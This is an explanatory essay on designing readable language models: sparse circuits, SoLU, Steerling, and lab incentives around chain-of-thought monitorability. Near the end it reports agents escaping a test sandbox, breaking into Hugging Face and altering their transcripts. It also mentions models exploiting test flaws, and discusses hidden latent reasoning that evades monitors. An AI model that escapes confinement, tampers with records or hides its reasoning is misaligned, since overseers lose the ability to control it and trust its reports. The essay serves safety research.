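Fourfold and sixfold growth are the ends of Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval. The bottom row shows what would happen if growth in frontier training slowed to match growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips. This could happen. Epoch AI suggests that within a few years the top laboratories may use a much larger share of the world's computing power, and could then expand only about as fast as total production. Longer training runs also account for about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile and expects frontier developers to reach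 that limit around 2027.

The lag would stay the same over time because opaque models would keep improving too. In December 2026, a transparent model 2.9 years behind would match the opaque models of early 2024, when GPT-4 was less than a year old. A model 4.3 years behind would match those of summer 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT.

These comparisons are rough, because compute is only one source of progress. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new techniques for *post-training*, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, let developers use about a tenth of the compute in the earlier stage with no loss of performance. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, although the largest training runs were growing fivefold a year. If such techniques worked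 equally well on transparent models, each year of progress would equal more than a fivefold increase in compute, and the lag in ability would be shorter than in the table. But if they worked only on dense models, the lag would be longer and would keep growing.

The calculation also assumes the penalty is the same for a huge model as for a small one. Its largest omission is the cost of running the model. A developer trains a model once but pays for computation every time someone uses it. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI charges $8 per million tokens (word fragments) that its GPT-6.2 Astra model reads and $40 per million it writes. If an equally capable transparent model took 100 times as much computation to run, and the price rose in proportion, those charges would be $800 and $4,000.

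Better chips would gradually lower the transparent model's running costs, but bigger training budgets would not. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, chips alone would take between 11 and 12 years to bring a transparent model that costs 100 times as much to run down to the opaque model's current running cost, and about 17 years if it costs 1,000 times as much, but the opaque model would also be cheaper to run by then.

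Customers already care about much smaller differences. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) remark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, is not worth its price for many tasks.

### Would developers accept the cost?

The leading companies' models are very close in capability. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. By 17 November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) had reported that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A month earlier, older Anthropic and OpenAI models shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The order also depends on the test. Artificial Analysis ranks Fable 5.2 first, while Kan and colleagues put GPT-6.2 Astra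 first. Since a lead can disappear in about a week, a company that accepted a three-year lag would be giving up on competing at the frontier.

Developers consider cost and speed as well as performance when they decide which model to deploy. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor because it was under pressure from competitors and could not scale up its new post-training methods in time. OpenAI also sells GPT-6.2 Sol, which scores about as well as the older GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of the cost per task. A transparent model that is weaker and also more expensive to run is therefore at a further disadvantage.

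Developers do sometimes give up performance for safety. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that the related Mythos model lacked. Fable scored 84.3 percent on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and Mythos scored 88 percent. Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* (2026) takes the difference as a sign that the safeguards reduced capability but left most of it intact. Linford's *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (2026) reports that Anthropic did much the same in November, when it reserved the version of Fable 5.2 without safeguards for vetted groups. So at least one leading company will accept a loss of a few percentage points, but this is no evidence that it would accept falling several years behind in capability.

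The remaining premise, that work on a weaker model protects nobody from a stronger one, has exceptions. A transparent model protects people wherever it replaces an opaque one, which it can do in the many jobs that don't need a frontier model. But for researchers who mainly fear the most capable systems, the premise holds unless law or an agreement prevents anyone from deploying the stronger model. If every leading developer had to use a transparent design above some level of capability, all of them would take on its disadvantages and none would lose customers to an opaque rival. This is Christiano's first option, paying the tax through coordination.

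Governments can already remove a model from the market, as the US government did with Fable 5, according to Towards AI. Requiring a whole industry to change how it builds models would be a much bigger step. A government might accept a small loss of performance for safety, but it would find it hard to limit its own companies to the performance of 2022 or 2024 models while other countries carried on.

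## What happened when language models were trained to be easier to read?

Several groups have trained language models to be readable, so there is some evidence of the tradeoffs. Anthropic's attempt in 2022 barely reduced performance but left much of the network hard to understand. OpenAI's attempt in 2025 produced circuits small enough to draw in full, but the method requires far too much compute for frontier models. In 2026, a company called Guide Labs reported a design that requires much less compute, though it makes only one part of the model readable.

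### Softmax linear units

By 2022 Anthropic's interpretability team had reverse engineered tiny transformers made only of attention heads. Full transformers also have layers of neurons, and despite a lot of effort, the team understood almost nothing about the first such layer in any model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, pointed out that the team was in an unusual position because it also designed the networks it was trying to decode. They compared this to reverse engineering a program while also designing the chip that runs it.

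They changed one operation. Language models of the time mostly used a smoother relative of ReLU, which treats each neuron separately. The team replaced it with the *softmax linear unit*, or SoLU, which makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Each neuron's fraction, known as its softmax, lies between 0 and 1, and the fractions add up to 1. Exponentials grow so fast that the most active neurons account for nearly all of the total.

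| Values going into four neurons | Values coming out |
|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

In the middle row, the two strong neurons reduce the output of the two weak ones almost to zero. The other two rows show why SoLU should discourage superposition. The inputs in both rows have the same overall strength, a vector length of 4. A signal carried by a single neuron passes through almost unchanged, but one spread over four neurons loses three quarters of its strength. Training should therefore tend to give an important feature its own neuron.

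The neurons looked much clearer. But the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller, and the loss was greater for larger models. The superposition hypothesis predicts a loss like this.

The team then added layer normalisation, an operation that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, after SoLU, and the performance came back. Elhage and colleagues trained models with one to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. Each performed as well as an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size, and training slowed by less than 1 percent. They cared about performance and training speed because they wanted companies to adopt the change. They thought that asking a company to spend millions of dollars more for an equally good model would be "a tough sell", however readable the result.

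To test whether the neurons were clearer, some of the researchers judged 600 of them without knowing which came from SoLU models. For each neuron, they saw about 20 passages that made it fire strongly and had a minute or two to decide whether a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80 percent of the strongest firings. In models of up to 40 layers, about 35 percent of ordinary neurons passed, compared with about 60 percent of SoLU neurons. In the 64-layer model, the figures were 33 percent and 42 percent. The researchers did not know why the gap was so much smaller. Neurons in larger models may represent subtler ideas that take more than two minutes to recognise, or SoLU may work less well at that size.

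The clearer neurons revealed a good deal about how language models are organised. Early layers contained neurons that recognised a word in only one language, such as "die" in German but not in English or Dutch. Neurons in the middle layers responded to more abstract properties, including one that fired on a number only when it was a count of people. Late layers turned ideas back into fragments of words.

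The team then examined how layer normalisation had restored performance. Normalisation enlarges activations that are small overall. SoLU shrinks a feature that is spread over many neurons, but if no strong neuron dominates the layer, normalisation can scale the feature up again so that later layers can use it as before. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the network was storing hidden features in this way.

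One researcher checked a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", sorting about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. After normalisation, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word. The check was informal and the researcher knew which examples were which, but the difference was large.

This is a serious problem for auditing, because someone who read only the clear neurons could believe they understood the whole layer while features they never saw still influenced the output. An auditor wouldn't make that mistake with an obviously unreadable network.

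The team also stopped trusting its two-minute test. In a note added later, Elhage and colleagues explain that a neuron's strongest activations reveal little about what it does when it fires weakly. The problem gets worse when researchers use the test to choose architectures, because a design can score well by making only the strong activations easier to interpret.

Experiments with SoLU gave some evidence about why networks are hard to read. Performance fell when Elhage and colleagues discouraged superposition and recovered when normalisation allowed it again. They called this the first real evidence for the superposition hypothesis, though it was circumstantial.

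Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, find that the neurons of ordinary language models describe a computation as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do. This suggests that ordinary neurons may not have needed replacing, and that the usual tools for untangling them help less than people had assumed. It doesn't show that each neuron has a single meaning.

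### Three ways out

*Toy Models of Superposition*, published by the same team three months after the SoLU paper, sets out the team's options and explains why superposition matters so much for safety. To be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone, an auditor would like to go through a complete list of its features and show that none of them takes part in deception. The auditor could use the list of neurons if the network had no superposition, but nobody has a complete list of features for a network with superposition.

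They saw three ways to get one:

1. Train models that have no superposition.
2. Train models as usual, then work out which directions in activation space correspond to features.
3. Change the training so that models have less superposition, or a kind that is easier to untangle afterwards.

Removing superposition turned out to be easy in very small networks. Adding a penalty on the total size of the activations, λ‖h‖₁, to the training loss was enough. Superposition also appeared and disappeared abruptly as conditions changed, which gave researchers some hope of eliminating it completely.

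Avoiding superposition is difficult in a real language model because language is full of rare features, which superposition can store using few neurons. For example, language models contain information about several of the paper's own authors, whose names presumably appear far less than once in a million tokens. A model with a separate neuron for each such person would need an enormous number of neurons, nearly all of them idle at any moment.

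Elhage and colleagues saw a possible way round this. In practice, models are limited by the amount of computation they require, and idle neurons add to it only because ordinary networks calculate their values anyway. If a model could skip idle neurons, a designer could split a neuron with five meanings into five neurons with one meaning each without adding computation. Mixture-of-experts models partly do this, since experts that handle German can stay switched off while the model processes French. The team therefore expected these models to have less superposition. They thought a competitive model without superposition remained plausible, but did not claim that mixture-of-experts models were the answer.

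The second option, untangling a finished model, avoids this drawback but is harder in other ways. Researchers don't know how many features to look for, and they might have to analyse the activations of millions of neurons on billions of words. They also can't change the superposition that training produced, whereas someone designing a model can use the training process to discourage it.

Anthropic's team tried all three approaches. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why they gave up on the first, training models without superposition. They had expected such models to be possible but weak, and thought that even weak ones would be very useful for research. They even trained models in which only one neuron in a layer could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, because features cannot overlap if they are never active in the layer together.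 But single neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

For example, suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and has to predict the next word. The text always contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, and each is followed by a different word. Training minimises the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct word.

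- If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time. Otherwise it has to guess among three words, which costs ln 3. The average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words. The average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The second neuron has two meanings but gives a lower loss, so training favours it. Bricken and colleagues concluded that a language model will generally do better by representing many features ambiguously than by representing a few cleanly, and that changing the architecture cannot give every neuron a single meaning. They turned to sparse autoencoders, which avoid this problem because they are trained to minimise squared error rather than the language model's loss.

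Anthropic thus preferred reverse engineering partly because it had tried the alternative. But the argument applies only when a model has more features than neurons. With four neurons, the model in the example could represent each feature with its own neuron and predict every word perfectly. A network with enough neurons for all its features might still be readable, if someone could find a way to build one.

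### Removing almost all the connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took roughly this approach, restricting a network's weights much more than its activations and making the network wider to compensate. A model with twice as many neurons but the same number of nonzero weights has fewer connections per neuron. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which should make it harder for training to spread one concept over many neurons.

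The researchers used an architecture close to that of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and trained it on Python code. After every training step, they kept the weights farthest from zero in each table and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then steadily reduced the share over roughly the first half of training, until only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. The training algorithm still calculated a change for every weight, including those at zero, so a connection could return if it became useful. A milder rule allowed about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero at a time.

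To measure how readable the models were, the team wrote 20 small tasks in which a model must choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python has different ways of adding to each.

For each task, the team then searched for the smallest part of the model that could do it. A second round of training, called *pruning*, decides which parts to keep by rewarding correct answers and penalising the number of parts kept. Deleting a part means freezing it at its average activation, so it no longer carries information about the particular input. The remaining parts form the circuit, and the team measured readability by the number of connections in it.

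By this measure, the sparse models were far more readable than dense models with the same loss, with circuits roughly 16 times smaller. Making a model sparser without widening it made it more readable but less capable. Widening it while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both readability and capability.

### How a sparse model closes a quotation mark

The clearest circuit closes strings in Python, where a string that opens with a single or double quotation mark must end with the same mark. The whole circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and the channels that carry information between layers) and 9 connections.

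It relies on an attention head. Each earlier token gives the head two things: a *key*, which affects how much attention the token gets, and a *value*, which is the information the head will copy from it. The current token supplies a *query*, and the head attends most to the tokens whose keys match the query. The circuit works as follows:

1. The model turns each token into a list of numbers. An opening double mark and an opening single mark produce different numbers.
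2. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active for either kind of mark. It detects that there is a quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
3. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's as its value. The last token always sends the same positive query, so the head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.
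4. If the copied value is positive, the model predicts a double mark. If it is negative, the model predicts a single one.

To check this, Gao and colleagues froze everything outside the circuit, and the model could still do the task. When they removed only the circuit, it failed badly. The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to the circuit. In a dense network, each neuron connects to thousands of others, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

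The team used its understanding of a second circuit to predict a mistake the model would make. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a high average indicates a nested list. But the average falls as the text gets longer, so the team expected the model to mistake a very long nested list for a flat one. It did, and closed such lists with too few brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so studying the readable model had revealed a fault in them too.

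The team interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The other two were messier. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts the team left out of its explanation have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced this circuit without examples of the task, and an auditor looking for Olah's unknown problems would have none.

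### The cost, and a bridge back to dense models

Part of the sparse models' 100-fold to 1,000-fold compute penalty might be avoidable. Many neurons permanently stop activating during training, for example. But AI chips are built to multiply full tables of numbers, and skipping zeros scattered through those tables saves little computing time. Gao and colleagues therefore think that networks like theirs will probably never approach the efficiency of dense ones. They also had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

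OpenAI's researchers saw the best-known recent experiment in designing a transparent language model mainly as a way to get better at reverse engineering, and they never planned to replace frontier models this way. Leo Gao, who led the work, calls interpretable training "a downside of our approach" in the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. The team accepted that downside because the training made the circuits so clean. OpenAI likewise presents the research as a complement to analyzing finished dense networks.

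One plan is to use sparse models as biologists use fruit flies. The team would like to build a series of them, up to about the ability of GPT-3, and catalogue their circuits. If Olah's idea of universality is right and dense models form similar circuits, researchers would know what to look for in a frontier model. With current methods, a sparse model as able as GPT-3 would need at least 100 times GPT-3's training compute, which by common estimates is more than GPT-4 used.

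The other plan is to connect a sparse model to a particular dense one. Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an already trained dense model, with a small translator, or *bridge*, between the two at each stage. One half of a bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half converts them back. Training also includes mixed runs, which begin in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. It rewards the sparse model and the bridges when a mixed run ends in the same prediction the dense model would make alone.

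Researchers can then find a meaningful part of the sparse model, change it, and carry the change across to the dense model. In one test, the team gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's representation of the quote type from double to single, then carried that change across. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

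These two examples come from a four-layer model, so they are weak evidence for a method meant to explain much larger ones. People can read a bridged sparse model, but what they learn applies to the dense model only to the extent that the two compute in the same way. Researchers have to test that, as they do with a sparse autoencoder. Because copying a whole frontier model would take too much compute, Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models only on narrow, important kinds of text, such as text involving deception or refusals.

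### Do the circuits show what the model really does?

The strongest criticism of this work concerns pruning. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiments with small sparse models trained on simple children's stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits than dense ones, clearly on two tasks and less so on a third. But Drori found several signs that the models were not actually using these circuits, even though the circuits looked easy to understand.

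Drori also tested the pruning procedure on a nonsense task. Normally, a model that reads "when rita went to the woods," should continue with "she". Drori used the procedure to look for a circuit that would instead continue with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. No model had learned to do this, because nobody writes that way. The procedure still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got it right more than 95 percent of the time. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, so the nonsense circuit was harder to find, but a method meant to reveal what a model does should not have found it at all.

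Some individual parts also played different roles in the full and pruned models. In one full model, an attention head picked out the person's name. In the pruned version, the same head attended equally to every word, and the model got the answer another way. Another node seemed to identify questions in the pruned model, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence was unrelated to whether the sentence was a question.

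Drori's last test compared how a circuit and its model handle unfamiliar cases. The task was to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". The two people in the sentences used for pruning were always of opposite sexes, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the pronoun to the first name, which is correct, or by choosing the pronoun for the opposite sex to the second name, which is a shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 produced a circuit that did the task well. On sentences with two men or two women, the full model was still right 81 percent of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong, because pruning had found the shortcut.

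This seems to happen because pruning has thousands of parts to choose from, so it can find a combination whose removal happens to leave the right answer behind. One commenter on Drori's post, who had seen the same thing in another method, proposes a tougher test in which an adversary switches deleted parts back on, choosing those that do the most harm. This should distinguish circuits that the model really uses from those that depend on a convenient set of deletions.

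Drori attributes the flaw to the pruning and says the results are little evidence about whether training sparse models is a good idea. Drori also deleted parts by setting them to zero rather than to their average, because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. The experiments therefore don't show how wrong OpenAI's own circuits are. But the 16-fold difference in size depends on pruning, and nobody will know how much of it is real until someone repeats the comparison with a stricter method.

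People who reverse-engineer dense models face the same problem. Cross-layer transcoders, a popular tool for tracing circuits, are extra networks that learn to imitate a model's layers using readable features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a toy network whose workings are known. The transcoders can replace a calculation that takes several steps with a sum of one-step calculations, which gives the right answers but hides how the network reached them. So Drori's findings are a reason to distrust pruned circuits, but they don't justify preferring dense networks.

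### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) avoid pruning and ask whether people can understand a single weight across all of a model's training text, not only on one task.

They remove one weight from an otherwise intact model and record which predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes a short rule, as a line or two of code, for when the weight matters. The researchers then test the rule. They write L₀ for the loss of the intact model, L₁ for its loss without the weight, and L_f for its loss when the weight is present only where the rule applies:

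recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

A recovery of 1 means the rule covers every place where the weight helps. They also test the reverse, keeping the weight only where the rule does not apply, which should recover almost nothing. A rule passes if the first recovery is at least 0.75, the second is at most 0.25, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text. Without the last condition, "this weight always matters" would pass for every weight.

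For example, the rule for one weight in OpenAI's sparse model is that it has an effect only when the current word is "import" or "from", which Python programs use to load other code. Restoring the weight only at those words recovered all of its effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered none.

| Model | Weights that pass on new text | Weights that pass reliably on ten further samples |
|---|---|---|
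| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The figures count only nonzero weights. Drori's two models are the best comparison because they share an architecture and training data, and the sparse one has about six times as many reliably explained weights. The test leaves the rest of the network in place, so pruning cannot explain the gap. The gap is good evidence that sparse training itself makes networks easier to read.

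Even so, about 85 percent of the nonzero weights in the best model have no reliable explanation. The percentages can shift by as much as 30 points depending on which language model writes the rules, though the four models always rank in the same order. The rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the calculation. The method also cannot express rules about meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, so it probably misses some weights that people could understand.

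### A cheaper kind of transparency

Researchers have tried several other designs, mostly on small models. *Codebook features* force a layer to build its activations from a few entries in a learned list of vectors, so people can see which entries the model used. *Bilinear layers* replace functions such as ReLU with the product of two weighted sums, which lets researchers analyse a layer from its weights alone. Gao and colleagues would like to combine sparse weights with mixtures of experts, because switching off most of the network would save computation and might also discourage superposition.

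Guide Labs has built a much larger model. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model with 8 billion parameters that can trace any word it produces to the parts of the prompt that mattered, to concepts people understand, and to similar passages in its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built it.

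The design extends the concept bottleneck. The company first assembled a list of more than 33,000 concepts, from broad topics such as sport to narrow ones such as ranked-choice vote counting, and used software to label over a trillion tokens of training text with them. It then placed a concept module near the end of the network, just before the model chooses a word. The module rebuilds the network's internal state h as a sum of three parts:

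h = known concepts + concepts the model discovered for itself + remainder

The model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of h with a vector for that word. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the score splits exactly into a contribution from each concept and one from the remainder. Anyone can see how much "Mediterranean cuisine" added to the score for "olive", or reduce that concept and see the output change. Unlike an ordinary bottleneck model, this one can also use information that is not on the list, through the discovered concepts and the remainder.

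Tracing an output to the prompt depends on another choice, which was to train Steerling to fill in blanked-out words. Researchers can test whether a word in a prompt mattered by blanking it out and seeing what changes, because Steerling's training included blanks like this throughout. Most language models were not trained this way, so their response to a missing word may be a poor guide to whether the word mattered.

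The company's most important claim is that the concept module makes models only slightly worse, and that this gap does not widen as they grow. Madsen and colleagues found this by training models with and without the module over a thousandfold range of compute. Readability also improved with scale, by the company's own measures. The module takes up 4 percent of Steerling's parameters, and the share would be smaller in a larger model. If the result holds for frontier models, it contradicts the premise that a readable model must perform far worse than an ordinary one.

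The comparison with other companies' models is less clear. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives average scores on seven benchmarks:

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 |
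| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 |

Steerling beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, which used about twice its compute, and comes about 11 percent below the average of all six models. But its lead over those two depends on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, where it scores 44.4 against their 13.1 and 17.4. Without that test, both would be slightly ahead. Guide Labs gave Steerling extra training on code and mathematics, which probably explains the difference. Steerling is also ten points behind LLaDA, which similarly learned by filling in blanks. The models all had different training data, so the table cannot show how much the concept module itself lowers performance. Guide Labs' own comparison of the model with and without the module is better evidence.

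On either comparison, the penalty is far smaller than the 100-fold or 1,000-fold penalty for sparse weights. Guide Labs keeps its penalty small by making much less of the model readable. The concept module sits on top of an ordinary dense transformer that contains nearly all of the parameters. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand the whole model. Their guarantees apply to specific questions about its outputs.

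Suppose Steerling gives bad financial advice, and an operator sees that the concept "investment fraud" contributed heavily to the answer. The operator could suppress the concept at once, but could not tell from the concepts why the network activated it or whether it would do so again for a different customer. A concept may also hold information that its label doesn't mention, as in Madsen and colleagues' example of a concept labelled "sports" that also contains information about gender. Someone who changed that concept could correctly predict the effect from the numbers, but the label would mislead them about why it happened.

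In Guide Labs's design, the layers before the concept module are as opaque as any others. A model that had learned to behave well only during training would do most of the relevant computation in those layers. The module might expose the result if it matched a concept that someone recognised, but an auditor would still have to reverse engineer a dense network to find out how the model had reached it. The hidden features in SoLU models posed a similar danger.

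## Who decides how a frontier model is built?

Even a transparent design that cost nothing extra would protect people from frontier models only if the companies that build them adopted it. Most interpretability researchers assume they cannot make this happen, so they study whatever models the companies produce. This assumption is more accurate for some researchers than for others. In 2025, a group that included several company insiders tried to influence how developers build their models.

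### What companies weigh

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that a company directly sets only a few things when it makes a model, including the basic architecture. But companies publish very little about who chooses the architecture or how. OpenAI has not described its procedure, though its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has publicly defended the design of a new model, which suggests that he has a large say. Outsiders have to infer the criteria from employees' remarks.

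Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that any monitoring of a deployed model must be cheap, because doubling the cost of running Gemini would double the budget Google needs for it. Nanda was talking about monitors, but the same reasoning applies to an architecture that needs more computation for every word. If doubling the cost is hard to justify, the 100-fold increase for a weight-sparse model is out of the question.

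Nanda favours monitors called *probes*, simple statistical classifiers that read a model's activations to detect one thing, such as a harmful request. Probes add very little computation. A model with N weights does roughly 2N arithmetic operations per token, and a probe that reads d activations does roughly 2d. If N is 100 billion and d is 10,000, the probe increases the computation by about one ten-millionth.

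The team that trained OpenAI's weight-sparse models also considered the cost of running models. OpenAI has two plans for overcoming the inefficiency of sparse training. One is to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models, because it considers dense models "fundamentally more efficient to deploy". The other is to find more efficient ways to train interpretable models, which it thinks might be easier to put into production.

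Habit probably matters too. Nanda thinks machine learning researchers tend to ignore what happens between input and output because a decade of progress has come from scale. A researcher who proposes redesigning a model to make it easier to understand is asking colleagues to care about something that has rarely improved their results.

### Insiders, academics and auditors

Researchers inside a lab are closest to the decision. Anthropic's interpretability team could test softmax linear units at a scale that few people elsewhere could afford, but even that team looked for a change that would cost companies almost nothing. Nanda thinks interpretability helps most once a model exists, when a company has to test it, monitor it and investigate its failures. His team once investigated a model that seemed to be acting to preserve itself and found that it was just confused. Such work needs methods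 that apply to the model the company has trained.

Academics have less influence over frontier models but more freedom in choosing what to study. Amodei calls interpretability a natural fit for them, since much of it doesn't require huge computing resources, and they can download models whose developers have released the weights. They can also design transparent architectures, and Guide Labs, which isn't a frontier developer, has done so. But academics usually can't show that a design still works at frontier scale, which a company would presumably want to see before adopting it, so there is reason to doubt that anyone will use their designs.

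Outside auditors have the least choice, because they must examine the model they are asked about. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped from their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a blog post that quotes METR's report, writes that they had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' writing and the message board the agents had used. They could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Some agents had looked for ways to alter their transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in about 7 percent of those it evaluated.

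The investigators might have been able to check those transcripts by reading the model's activations, but they would have needed access to the model. A more transparent architecture might also have helped, but by then it was too late to ask for one.

Post-hoc methods suit all three groups because the developer only has to provide access to a finished model. Regardless of how well the methods work, an insider can use them without slowing the product down, an academic can use them without paying for training, and an auditor can apply them to the model being audited.

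### The request to keep reasoning readable

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) is the best test of whether researchers can influence architecture. It discusses the *chain of thought*, the text that a model produces while it works on a problem, before it gives its answer. A second system can read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour. For example, models have sometimes written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test.

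Frontier models already have one form of transparency, the chain of thought, which depends partly on their architecture. It is an incomplete account of a model's computation, so reading it is no substitute for mechanistic interpretability. Information in a transformer passes upward through a fixed number of layers. Attention heads can carry it to later tokens, but not back to an earlier layer. It can return to the bottom layer only when the model writes a token, which becomes new input. Any chain of steps longer than the number of layers must therefore pass through the text at some point.

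Korbak and colleagues conclude that a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory for tasks that are hard enough. People can usually read this chain of thought because the model learned to write from human text. The authors admit that a model might leave out incriminating reasoning, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

A different architecture could remove a model's need to write down its reasoning. In *latent reasoning*, the model passes its internal activations back to itself instead of a word. This is attractive because activations can hold much more information than a word. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6). A list of 10,000 activations, stored at 16 bits each, can hold up to 160,000 bits, but people cannot read it directly.

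The paper asked frontier developers to do three things:

1. Develop standard ways to measure how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning.
2. Publish the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models.
3. Take the results into account when deciding how to train a model and whether to deploy it.

Korbak and colleagues suggested that developers "might consider whether to proceed" with an architecture that lacks readable reasoning, and explain the decision in the system card if they deploy the model. They also suggested going back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became less readable during training. However, they thought a small loss of readability could be justified if it made a model much better aligned.

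This request was mild and easier to grant than one for a transparent architecture, because companies only had to keep a useful property that their models already had. The authors, who included Pachocki, Nanda and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote as individuals, but some of them could do a good deal to carry out the request.

### What developers did

Measurement and publication have gone fairly well. OpenAI built a set of tests, described in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a method that needs fewer resources, in which an ordinary language model rates the reasoning using a prepared prompt.

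OpenAI also appears to show restraint in training. It aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write reassuring text whatever it is doing. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded chains of thought while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear sign that this made the models harder to monitor, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

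Architecture has been more contentious. On 1 September 2026, The Information reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra with a technique called *recurrent depth*. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the technique lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and is commercially valuable because it gets better performance from a smaller, cheaper model.

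Recurrent depth means running the same layers more than once before producing a token. Suppose a model has 60 layers and runs the middle 30 three times. Each token then passes through 15 + 90 + 15 = 120 layers, although the developer has to store weights for only 60. This doubles the longest chain of steps the model can compute without writing text. With many more repetitions, the model might need to write very little text.

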